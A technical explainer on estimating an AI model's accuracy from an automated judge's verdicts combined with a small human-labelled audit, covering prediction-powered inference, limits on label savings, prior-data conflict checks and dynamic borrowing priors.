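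They also derive an estimator with the smallest variance that large samples allow. It replaces each verdict with the estimated probability that an output with that verdict is good. In the invented audit, 27 of the 36 passed outputs were good (0.75), as were 3 of the 24 rejected ones (0.125). The evaluator passed 60% of all the outputs and rejected 40%, so the estimate is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50. These probabilities come from the new model's outputs, which avoids the bias found earlier when they were carried over from the old model.

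The two shares differ by 0.625, which equals the PPI++ weight. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the efficient estimator and optimally tuned PPI++ are equivalent in large samples. For scores on a scale, the efficient estimator can do better because the relationship between score and quality may not be linear.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. They did not report intervals from the labels alone, but the usual formula gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 for 41 to 49 labels. These rather weak judges therefore do not seem to have reduced the number of labels needed.

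Lee and colleagues made that comparison for the Rogan-Gladen correction. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must exceed about 0.71 for the correction to beat counting the labels, even at the most favourable accuracy, 0.50. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes reached that threshold, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The correction is worth its extra variance when the error rates come from another source, such as a past record. PPI++ is the better choice for a team with a random audit and no record to borrow from.

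### A limit on the labels saved

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using the same labels and pass-or-fail verdicts can have a lower variance than optimally tuned PPI. Verdicts can therefore multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²),

where the correlation is between labels and verdicts on the new model's outputs. For the invented evaluator the squared correlation is 0.375, so the limit is 1.6 and the 60 labels are worth at most 96. Running the evaluator on a million more outputs would not raise that limit.

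Their main result applies to evaluators that agree with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the assessed model succeeds. The squared correlation is then at most one half, so the verdicts at best double the value of the labels.

An evaluator that passed every output would agree with the labels as often as the model succeeds, but it would provide no information. An evaluator that agrees with the labels no more often than this can still reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the model's accuracy, but only to a limited extent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and an evaluator catches all of them but also rejects 100 good outputs. It agrees with the labels 90% of the time, which equals the model's accuracy, and it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.8.

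High agreement doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed either. If a model is right 95% of the time and an evaluator passes a random 95% of its outputs, the verdicts match the correct labels on 90.5% of outputs and the raw pass rate is correct on average. But the verdicts are uncorrelated with the labels, so using them doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations. With pass-or-fail verdicts, they found that the limit on the savings factor was below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped a little. Their argument allows larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, if the evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

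The limit also falls as models improve. With sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.70, it drops from 1.6 at 50% accuracy to 1.18 at 95%. Borrowing can appear to escape the limit because the record adds labels for another model's outputs, and the resulting estimate is unbiased only if the old error rates hold for the new model.

### Comparing two versions

Verdicts save even fewer labels in a comparison between two similar models. Li simulated audits of the 20 pairs of successive coding agents by drawing tasks at random and using the test results for both versions as labels. With 80 tasks, the 95% intervals for the difference in success rate were as follows:

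| Method | Average width | Share containing the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 14.9 points | 94.3% |
| PPI | 19.8 points | not given |
| PPI++ | 14.2 points | 94.1% |

The three judges' verdicts narrowed the interval by about 5%. Labelling more of the tasks on which a judge gave the two versions different verdicts did not help; the interval was then 15.0 points wide. Intervals computed from the judges' verdicts alone contained the true difference in only 80% of comparisons.

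PPI++ is less dependable in very small audits because it estimates its weight from the same few labels. Its intervals contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 tasks and 94.4% with 160. Li suggests treating 40 tasks as a rough minimum and using the wider Student-t intervals.

The saving is small because successive versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ say anything about which is better. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, and the variances are equal,

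gain for the difference = gain for one model × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ).

The gain is the label multiplier minus one, r is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same task, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on those results. The median r for the coding agents was 0.615. At that r, the invented evaluator's gain of 0.6 for one model would shrink to 0.23 for the difference between the two versions if its errors on them were uncorrelated.

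Better evaluators save somewhat more labelling. On the web-browsing data, PPI++ cut the confidence interval's width at 80 tasks from 15.8 to 13.8 points. But telling close versions apart still takes many labels. Li calculates that when two versions' results differ on a quarter of tasks, detecting a five-point difference on future tasks with 80% power takes 778 labelled pairs without a judge, or 613 with a judge as informative as the median one in that study.

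An evaluator with an excellent record may still help little in comparing two versions of a model. Its record may include many easy tasks that both versions handle alike, but the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. In the web-browsing data, the evaluators' J averaged 0.55 on tasks where two agents' results differed and 0.67 on the rest.

Li also shows how to convert verdicts into an equivalent number of labels. If the difference in verdicts is on average proportional to the true difference, a test using verdicts on N tasks has the same power as one using N × correlation² labelled pairs. For the coding agents, the median correlation between the judged and the true difference was 0.213, so verdicts on all 250 tasks would be equivalent to about 11 labelled pairs, even without any bias. A longer record would give more precise estimates of the evaluator's error rates but would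 not make those verdicts more informative. The team would learn more by labelling both models' outputs on a few dozen of the same tasks.

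## Checking whether the audit contradicts the record

The evaluator in the running example rejected 90% of the failures in its record but only 70% of those in the audit. Before combining the record and the audit, a team should ask whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. If the audit would be very surprising under the prior built from the record, the two are in *prior-data conflict*. Statisticians have standard checks for this, which work well when the change is large and the audit isn't too small. The checks are much worse at showing that nothing has changed, which a team needs to know to reuse old error rates.

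### What the record predicts

The *prior predictive distribution* gives the probability of every possible audit result before the audit takes place. To picture it, draw a specificity at random from the prior, use it to generate verdicts on 30 failed outputs, count the rejections, and repeat many times. For a Beta(a, b) prior there is an exact formula:

P(t rejections in n failures) = C(n, t) × B(a + t, b + n − t) / B(a, b),

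where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n, and B is the beta function. With the whole record as the prior, Beta(181, 21), an audit of 30 failures should come out like this:

| Rejections | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.140 | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.172 | 0.109 | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

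If the record described the new model, only about one audit in 200 would find 21 rejections or fewer.

Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed using this predictive distribution to criticise a model and the posterior to estimate its unknowns. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, define the tail probability for the check as the total probability of all results no more likely than the one observed. Here those results are the counts from 0 to 21, so the tail probability is 0.005. They warn that when it is this small, the posterior describes the parameters of a model whose relevance is in doubt.

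The check allows for sampling error in the record and gives a probability of 0.005. An ordinary significance test, which would treat the old specificity as exactly 0.90, would give 0.002. Bailey and Box show that the check approaches this test as the prior becomes more precise.

Penn follows the common practice of treating a probability below 0.05 as a sign of conflict. The software also converts the probability p into bits of surprise, −log₂(p). The audit scores 7.6 bits, about as surprising as seven or eight heads in a row from a fair coin. But the software relies on a normal approximation, which gives 0.023 for this audit, over four times the exact figure. The approximation is too high because it bases the standard error on the observed rate of 70%, where counts vary more than they do near the 90% expected under the prior. The exact calculation is easy enough that a team with a small audit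 should use it.

### A bad prior or a bad model

An audit can be surprising because the prior favours the wrong specificities, or because the model for the data is wrong, so that no specificity describes how the verdicts arose. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, separate these two failures. Enough new data will eventually outweigh a bad prior but won't fix a bad model, so Evans and Moshonov check the model first, and check the prior only if the model passes.

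Evans and Moshonov separate the check of the model from the check of the prior by using the *minimal sufficient statistic*, the shortest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown parameter. For independent verdicts with a common specificity, this is the number of rejections. They prove that once this count is known, the probability of the remaining details does not depend on the prior, so those details can be used to test the model and the count can be used to test the prior.

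Suppose the 30 failures were three failed attempts at each of ten tasks, and the nine that the evaluator passed were all the attempts at three of those tasks. If the verdicts were independent, every arrangement of nine passes among 30 attempts would be equally likely, but only 120 of the 14.3 million arrangements confine the passes to three tasks. The assumption of independence therefore fails, whatever the prior. The audit is closer to ten verdicts, seven of them rejections. Under the record's prior, the probability of seven or fewer rejections in ten is 0.08, so most of the apparent conflict came from counting the same evidence three times.

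Using the count also avoids a misleading result that Box's check can give on the full list of verdicts. If the evaluator rejected all 30 failures, that list would be more probable under the prior than any other single list. Its tail probability would therefore be 1, the value for the least surprising result possible. But the expected number of passes under the prior is about three, and the check on the count gives 0.09. For the actual audit, both versions give 0.005.

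In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead measure how far the data move the team's beliefs, using a distance between the prior and the posterior such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They then calculate the probability that data generated from the prior would move beliefs at least that far. In the example, the audit moves the mean specificity from 0.896 to 0.871, or 1.2 prior standard deviations. Only audits with nine or more wrongly passed failures move beliefs this far, so the probability is again 0.005.

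However, the two methods can disagree. With a flat prior, Evans and Moshonov's check for a proportion never finds a conflict. The divergence check still treats results at the extremes as more surprising, and gives 30 rejections out of 30 a probability of 2/31, or about 0.065. Nott and colleagues concede that one version of their check behaves strangely in this respect. Their method has the advantage of extending to hierarchical priors, where it can test each level separately. They also caution that these probabilities calibrate how surprising a result is and should not be read as measures of evidence.

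When the record covers several models, the team also needs to know which part of it conflicts with the audit. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) distinguishes conflict with the whole collection of past sources from conflict with particular ones. The three invented models from earlier had false acceptance rates of 10%, 14% and 20% on 200 failures each. The probability of an audit with nine or more wrongly passed failures is 0.005 under the first model's record, 0.03 under all three pooled, and 0.15 under the third model's record alone. The audit is therefore compatible with the record of the third and newest model, which the pooled probability alone would not show.

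### Small audits and vague priors

The same 70% rejection rate that raised a clear alarm with 30 failures gives a probability of 0.08 with ten, which is above the usual threshold. How often the check detects a real change depends heavily on the size of the audit. With the full record as the prior and a threshold of 0.05, the chances are:

| Failures in the audit | Wrong passes needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if specificity is 0.80 | Chance of an alarm if specificity is 0.70 |
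|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 6 | 20% | 58% |
| 30 | 7 | 39% | 84% |

If the false acceptance rate had doubled from 10% to 20%, even an audit of 30 failures would usually miss the change. Penn notes that such checks typically have too little power to support a yes-or-no decision, and therefore presents the bits of surprise as a continuous measure.

Larger samples can still be inconclusive. Even with 250 coding tasks, Li detected that changing error rates had distorted the comparison in only 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair. But across all the agents together, the same test was clearly positive for all three judges. Some of the other 28 comparisons may have been undistorted, but it would be a mistake to assume that all of them were.

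A vaguer prior also makes conflict harder to see, because it treats a wider range of results as unsurprising. Here is the same audit, with 21 rejections in 30 failures, under the power priors from earlier:

| Power given to the record | Prior | Tail probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(181, 21) | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | Beta(19, 3) | 0.08 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 1 |

With the record at a tenth of its weight, the check no longer finds a conflict. This is reasonable if the team chose the discount in advance because it expected evaluators to behave differently on different models. A specificity of 0.70 is then within the range it had allowed for. Widening the prior after seeing the conflict, until it disappears, is different. Evans and Moshonov consider this hard to justify scientifically, and *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that making the prior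 more diffuse to avoid a conflict biases the analysis.

Evans and Moshonov prefer collecting more data until the prior no longer matters. They suggest comparing the estimate from the informative prior with the one from a flat prior, and ignoring the conflict if the two differ by less than an amount that matters in practice. Using the peak of the posterior as the estimate, the difference in the running example is

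40 / (200 + n),

where n is the number of labelled failures, assuming the evaluator keeps rejecting 70% of them. At n = 30 the two estimates of specificity are 17 points apart. Bringing the difference down to five points would take 600 labelled failures, three times as many as the record itself contains. With the record at a tenth of its weight, the difference is 4 / (20 + n), and 60 would be enough. A team that finds a conflict will usually do better to rely on the audit alone, or on a prior that loses weight automatically when the audit disagrees with it, than to try to outvote the old labels.

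### The difference in Youden index

Fiedler proposes a different check for comparisons between models. The team labels some outputs from both models, estimates the evaluator's J on each, and puts a confidence interval around the difference. If the interval is far from zero, the team should not use the same error rates for both models. On the biology questions described earlier, with Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for J on Gemma 3 minus J on Qwen 2.5 ran from −0.456 to −0.125, which is far enough from zero to warrant separate error rates.

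The mathematics questions show what can happen when there is no warning. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.003:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3 | 0.397 | 0.642 |
| J on Qwen 2.5 | 0.516 | 0.671 |
| Difference in J | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Gap from raw pass rates | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) |
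| Gap from Qwen's error rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) |
| True gap | +0.003 | +0.003 |

For both judges, the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet full borrowing put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded the true gap. PPI++ with labels from each model estimated the gap at −0.009 and −0.008, and both intervals included the true value. Fiedler therefore calls an interval for the difference in J that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

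The problem is partly noise. Mistral Large's interval for the difference was 27 points wide, so a large change could have gone undetected. Comparisons between close models are also sensitive to small errors. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, a shift of about four points in Gemma 3's pass rate was enough to produce the whole six-point error.

J can also stay the same when both error rates change. Suppose an evaluator becomes more lenient, so that its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and its specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85. J remains 0.80, but the pass rate rises by five points at any level of accuracy, and full borrowing overstates accuracy by 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25 points. Comparing J values would not reveal this change, however many labels were available, so a team should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

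Checking J can also lose power because J combines sensitivity and specificity. In the typical audit of 60 outputs from the running example, the evaluator passed 27 of 30 good outputs and rejected 21 of 30 failures, so J fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The 95% interval for the change, −0.41 to +0.01, includes zero, although the check on specificity alone gave a p-value of 0.005. Sensitivity hadn't changed, so including it only added noise.

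### Testing for similarity

If a team borrows the whole record unless the audit raises an alarm, a smaller audit makes it more likely to borrow a record that no longer applies. With a true specificity of 0.70 and only ten failures in the audit, the team would borrow everything 65% of the time. For example, an audit with seven rejections in ten would raise no alarm, so the team would add it to the record and report an accuracy of 0.62 when the true value is 0.50. But that result is 4.6 times as likely at a specificity of 0.70 as at 0.90, so it is evidence of a change. Based on the audit alone, a 95% interval for specificity runs from 0.35 to 0.93.

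An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The team states the largest change in the error rate it could tolerate, called the margin, and assumes the true change is at least that large. It accepts the old error rate only if the audit's results would be improbable under that assumption.

The margin should follow from the error that the team can accept in its final estimate. Suppose half of the new model's outputs are failures and the old J is 0.80. A drop of 0.10 in specificity would then inflate the estimated accuracy by 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.80, or 6.25 points. If the team can live with that, its margin is 0.10, and it needs to rule out a specificity of 0.80 or lower. (A full equivalence test would also rule out a rise of 0.10, but here that would mean a perfect specificity. Tests that guard against a change in only one direction are called non-inferiority tests.)

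Ten failures are too few to show at the usual 5% level that the evaluator's specificity is above 0.80, because an evaluator with a specificity of exactly 0.80 would reject all ten with probability 0.107. With 30 failures, the evaluator passes the test if it makes no more than two mistakes, but it would do so only 41% of the time if its specificity were still 0.90. An 80% chance of passing requires 82 failures, with up to ten mistakes allowed. Finding that many failures means labelling about 164 random outputs if the model's accuracy is 50%, and about 1,640 if it is 95%.

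This calculation treats the old specificity of 0.90 as exact. Allowing for the sampling error in a record of 200 failures raises the number of failures needed from 82 to about 115. The calculation also assumes that the specificity has not changed. If it had fallen to 0.87, which is well within the margin, the evaluator would pass the 82-failure test only about half the time. Halving the margin to 0.05 would require about 280 failures, even if the old rate were exact.

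The 164 random labels would estimate the model's accuracy directly, with a standard error of 3.9 points, while the similarity test still allows the old specificity to introduce a bias of up to 6.25 points. A team that wants only one accuracy figure therefore has little reason to prove similarity first. Proving it is more useful if the team will evaluate the same model repeatedly, since Fiedler notes that once a judge has proved stable on a particular set of models, later evaluations of those models can share its error rates.

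### Re-scoring old labelled outputs

Many teams already run a check that takes less work. They keep a fixed set of labelled outputs, often called *anchors*, and have the evaluator mark them again at regular intervals. If its agreement with the labels changes, the team gets an alert.

Rerunning the judge on the recorded outputs is a good way to detect a changed evaluator. Suppose a provider updates the language model behind a judge without notice, and the judge now rejects 165 of the 200 failures in the record instead of 180. The outputs and labels are the same as before, so the drop can't come from a different mix of failures. It must come from a change in the judge or from randomness in its verdicts. The check can pick up small changes because it compares verdicts on identical outputs.

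But the result depends only on the evaluator and the anchors, and a new model changes neither. In the running example, the evaluator would still reject the same 180 of 200 old failures when the new model arrived, but would catch only 70% of the new model's failures. Adding more old outputs wouldn't help. Li makes this argument and concludes that anchors can show that a judge is stable, but not that it is accurate on the outputs under comparison. The wide differences between agents in the coding experiment, where the judges and their prompt never changed, show how much anchors can miss.

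Anchors are still useful alongside an audit, because together they help narrow down why the audit disagrees with the record. If the anchor results have changed, the evaluator has probably changed too, and the team should recount the evaluator's errors on the old outputs before comparing again. If the anchor results are steady, the cause is more likely to be the new model's outputs or a change in how people labelled them. Relabelling a few of the old outputs would help to distinguish between these two causes.

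## Letting the audit set the discount

A fixed power gives the record the same weight whether or not the audit agrees with it. With *dynamic borrowing*, the team commits in advance to a rule that gives the record less weight as the disagreement grows. Medical statisticians mostly use the robust mixture prior, the commensurate prior or the normalized power prior for this. All three work well when the agreement is clear, and also when the disagreement is large, if the audit is big enough. They do worst in between, when the evaluator has changed by an amount that the audit is too small to detect reliably.

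### A mixture of the record and a flat prior

Schmidli and colleagues proposed the robust mixture prior in 2014. It averages an informative prior and a vague one:

prior = w × informative prior + (1 − w) × vague prior.

In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026) treat the two parts as competing models, one in which the old data apply and one in which they are irrelevant. The weight w is then the probability the team assigns to the first model before the audit.

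Suppose the team puts a weight of 0.80 on the whole record, Beta(181, 21), and 0.20 on a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). The audit updates each part in the usual way, and it also updates the weight:

updated w = w × m₁ / [w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂].

Here m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the audit's exact result under the informative part and the vague part. If the record applies, 21 rejections in 30 failures has a probability of 0.0036. The flat prior makes all 31 possible counts equally likely, so its figure is 1/31, or 0.032. The record's weight therefore falls to

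0.80 × 0.0036 / (0.80 × 0.0036 + 0.20 × 0.032) = 0.31.

Full borrowing gives a mean specificity of 0.871 after the audit, and the flat prior gives 0.688. The mixture's mean is 0.310 × 0.871 + 0.690 × 0.688 = 0.74. Using this mean to correct the new model's 60% pass rate gives an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.61 under full borrowing and 0.49 from the audit's error rate alone.

The mean does not show that the updated distribution has two peaks, one near 0.70 and another near 0.87, because the audit has not settled which model is right. The standard deviation is 0.11, wider than the 0.08 from the audit alone, so adding 200 old labels has made the team less certain. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2025) treats two such peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict. It measures their separation by dividing the height of the lower peak by the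 height of the valley, and regards values above two as pronounced. Here the ratio is about 2.5. The team should report the whole interval, roughly 0.53 to 0.90, or label more failures.

A smaller audit with the same rejection rate barely changes the record's weight. Seven rejections in ten have a probability of 0.065 under the record and 0.091 under the flat prior, so the weight falls only from 0.80 to 0.74. The mean specificity is then 0.83, and the estimated accuracy is 0.59. If the true specificity is 0.70, the true accuracy is 0.50, and the mixture has removed little of the error.

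### Choosing the weight and the vague part

The starting weight matters little when the audit agrees with the record and a great deal when it doesn't:

| Starting weight | 27 of 30 rejected: weight, mean | 21 of 30 rejected: weight, mean | 7 of 10 rejected: weight, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87, 0.89 | 0.10, 0.71 | 0.42, 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.96, 0.90 | 0.31, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.81 | 0.93, 0.87 |

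Weru and colleagues recommend choosing the weight mainly by how plausible it is that the old and new data agree. They add that putting a prior on the weight doesn't avoid this choice, because it gives the same result as fixing the weight at the prior's mean.

They also suggest a tipping-point analysis, which finds the smallest starting weight that supports a given conclusion. If the new model needs an accuracy of 0.55 for release, the 30-failure audit supports release only if the starting weight is at least 0.87. The team can then ask whether anyone was that sure, before the audit, that the old specificity still held. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (Gu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to the old data, shifting them until the conclusion reverses. It also recommends repeating the analysis with no borrowing and with a different borrowing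 method.

The vague part looks harmless, but making it vaguer can increase borrowing. This effect is known as Lindley's paradox. The next table keeps the starting weight at 0.80 and the audit at 21 rejections in 30:

| Vague part | Effective sample size | Record's weight after the audit | Mean specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
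| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the audit contradicts the record, yet the record's weight rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior carries almost no information by the usual measure, but it puts nearly all its probability on specificities close to 0 or 1. As a result, 21 rejections in 30 are even less likely under that prior than under the record, so the record gains weight.

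For a proportion, a team can avoid this problem by using Beta(1, 1) or Beta(0.5, 0.5), which Weru and colleagues describe as standard choices. A normal prior on log-odds has no such accepted default, and a standard deviation of 10 or 100 would cause the same problem. Weru and colleagues mention a normal prior with mean 0 and variance π²/3, which roughly matches a flat prior on the proportion.

The informative part of the mixture can also be too narrow. Beta(181, 21) allows for sampling error in the record but not for ordinary differences between models, so the mixture fits a specificity of 0.80 poorly. Schmidli and colleagues used a meta-analytic-predictive prior for this part, which is wider because it includes the spread between past studies. After seven rejections in ten, replacing the full record with its one-tenth version, Beta(19, 3), lowers the mean specificity from 0.83 to 0.79.

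### Linking the old and new error rates

The commensurate prior gives the old and new models separate error rates and a parameter for how close they are. On the log-odds scale it is

new log-odds ~ Normal(old log-odds, 1/λ).

The precision λ controls how much the team borrows from the old error rate. If λ is very large, the old and new rates are practically equal and the team pools its labels. The old rate provides almost no information about the new one when λ is near zero. The team puts a prior on λ and updates it along with the error rates. A wide gap between the record and the audit is improbable when λ is large, so seeing one shifts the estimate of λ towards smaller values and gradually reduces the record's influence.

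In *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012) developed versions of this prior for common regression models. They warn that assuming no variation between studies, as researchers often do when they have only a few, can make a trial's error rates much worse if the old data are biased.

The estimate in the running example depends heavily on the prior on λ. This prior is easier to think about in terms of 1/√λ, the typical distance between the two models' log-odds. Suppose the team gives this distance a half-normal prior, which is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero. After 21 rejections in 30, the estimated specificity is about 0.82 with a scale of 0.25, 0.78 with a scale of 0.5, and 0.75 with a scale of 1. (These figures use normal approximations and convert the average log-odds back to a specificity.) A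 scale of 0.5 is reasonable for a team that would not be surprised by a false acceptance rate of 20% after a past rate of 10%.

### Treating the power as unknown

The *normalized power prior* keeps the power prior's formula but puts a prior on the power a, usually a beta distribution. For the invented record, the joint prior on the specificity s and the power is

Beta(s; 1 + 180a, 1 + 20a) × prior(a).

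The probability of 21 rejections in 30 depends on the power. It is 0.0036 at a power of 1, 0.0063 at 0.5, 0.030 at 0.1 and about 0.053 at 0.02. Powers that make the audit result more probable gain weight, and the final estimate averages over all powers using these weights. With a uniform prior on the power, its mean falls from 0.50 to about 0.27, and the mean specificity is 0.79.

"Normalized" means that the prior on s has a total probability of one at every value of a. An earlier version skipped this step, and *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains that multiplying the likelihood by a constant, which should never matter, then changed the answer. For example, a team could use the probability of the record's verdicts in their exact order or the probability of 180 rejections in any order. Both describe the same evidence, but the second is larger by a factor of about 1.6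 × 10²⁷, the number of possible orders. Without normalization, that factor, raised to the power a, would overwhelmingly favour full borrowing.

The normalized version has a different defect, which Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) prove in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*. If the prior on the power is Beta(p, q), even unlimited old and new data in perfect agreement can move it only to about Beta(p + ½, q). With a uniform prior, the mean power can therefore rise from 0.50 to at most about 0.60. If the evaluator rejected 27 of 30 failures, exactly matching the record, the mean would rise only to about 0.54.

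Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with two trials comparing the drugs fidaxomicin and vancomycin. The estimated effects were almost identical, at 0.16 and 0.15 on the log scale, each with a standard error of 0.06. Even so, the distribution of the power barely changed from uniform.

Their explanation is that two datasets, here the record and the audit, provide little information about how much datasets differ, no matter how many labels each contains. The same explanation applies to the commensurate prior.

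Disagreement has no such limit, and *ANPP* (2024) notes that if the old and new data differ at all, the power converges to zero as both datasets grow. If both kept growing, the team would therefore eventually discard a record whose specificity was only one point off. By then the record would add little to the audit, but the power would be a poor measure of how useful the record had been. If the record stayed at 200 failures, the formula from Pawel and colleagues implies that the average power would be near 0.59 for a one-point difference, even with an unlimited audit.

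A team can give high powers more prior probability, but it then borrows more when the record is wrong. After 21 rejections in 30, a Beta(1, 4) prior on the power, with mean 0.20, gives a specificity of 0.76. A Beta(4, 1) prior, with mean 0.80, gives 0.86. Pawel and colleagues also suggest fixing the power from outside knowledge, or using the single power that best predicts the new data, which is called empirical Bayes. Empirical Bayes does allow full pooling, but in the running example it picks a power of about 0.02, which makes the whole record worth about four labels.

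### Comparing the three priors

This table uses the mixture with a starting weight of 0.80, the commensurate prior with a scale of 0.5, and the normalized power prior with a uniform prior on the power:

| Audit | Flat prior, no record | Mixture | Commensurate | Normalized power | Full borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 rejected | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 21 of 30 rejected | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
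| 7 of 10 rejected | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The ranking depends on the settings, so the table does not show that the mixture is best. With a starting weight of 0.95, the mixture would give 0.81 in the second row. The mixture is practical, though, because a team can calculate it in a spreadsheet and debate its main setting as a probability. When the record covers several models, similar estimates can come from different amounts of borrowing. Ohigashi and colleagues found this in two case studies and recommend reporting how much each past source contributed.

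### Moderate changes do the most damage

The examples so far use particular audit results, but a team choosing a method needs to know how it performs over repeated audits. The next table gives the mixture's average error in specificity, or bias, over all possible audits, with the starting weight at 0.80. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error, which includes random variation as well as bias. All errors are in percentage points:

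| True specificity | Change from 0.90 | Bias, full borrowing, 30 failures | Bias, mixture, 30 failures | Bias, mixture, 10 failures | Total error, mixture, 30 failures | Total error, flat prior, 30 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.85 | −5 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.1 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.80 | −10 | +8.4 | +4.7 | +4.7 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | −15 | +12.7 | +4.9 | +6.4 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
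| 0.70 | −20 | +17.1 | +3.8 | +7.4 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| 0.60 | −30 | +25.8 | +1.2 | +7.3 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.50 | −40 | +34.5 | +0.3 | +5.9 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

With 30 failures, the bias peaks at about five points when specificity has fallen by 10 to 15 points, then shrinks as the audit detects larger changes. With ten failures, it peaks at nearly eight points, when specificity has fallen by about 25 points.

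If nothing has changed, the mixture cuts the total error from 5.7 points to 1.6. Once specificity has dropped by ten points, the mixture does worse than ignoring the record. At a drop of 20 points, its bias is only 3.8 points, but its total error is 11.6 because the estimate varies with whether the audit leads the team to keep the record or discard it.

Weru and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated trials with 20 new patients and 15 earlier ones. False positives peaked when the old data were wrong by about two of their own standard errors, which was large enough to mislead but too small for the method to discard them. At eight standard errors, the old data had almost no weight. But a normal vague part centred on the old data still pulled the estimate towards them, and for extreme differences the false positive rate eventually reached 100%. Giving the vague part heavier tails prevented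 this.

In simulated animal studies with yes-or-no outcomes, Menssen and colleagues found that robust priors allowed much smaller control groups under good conditions, but protected only partly against drift between old and new animals. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, argue that a single discount cannot distinguish between causes of disagreement. An evaluator's specificity might drop because the new model produces subtle failures more often, which reweighting the old labels could in principle correct, or because the evaluator now misses failures that it used to catch. All three priors respond to both changes by discounting all the old data. Huang and colleagues instead trained a neural network on simulated pairs of datasets. When outcomes had drifted strongly, its bias was as low as about a fifth of the best standard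 method's. But the network was trained only on the kinds of mismatch in its simulations, so it could still fail on a new kind of evaluator error.

### The limit on power gains

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that, for many common tests, dynamic borrowing cannot increase power if the false positive rate must stay below a strict limit. For those tests, it therefore cannot provide both more power when the record is right and strict protection against false positives when the record is wrong.

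The similarity test from the previous section shows why. The team wants evidence that the evaluator's specificity on the new model is above 0.80, and a false positive means accepting an evaluator that falls short. Suppose it accepts the evaluator when the probability of a specificity above 0.80 is at least 95%. With a flat prior and 30 failures, this allows two mistakes. With the mixture prior, it allows five:

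| Prior | Mistakes allowed | Accepted if specificity is 0.90 | Accepted if 0.80 | Accepted if 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 41% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Mixture | 5 | 93% | 43% | 8% |

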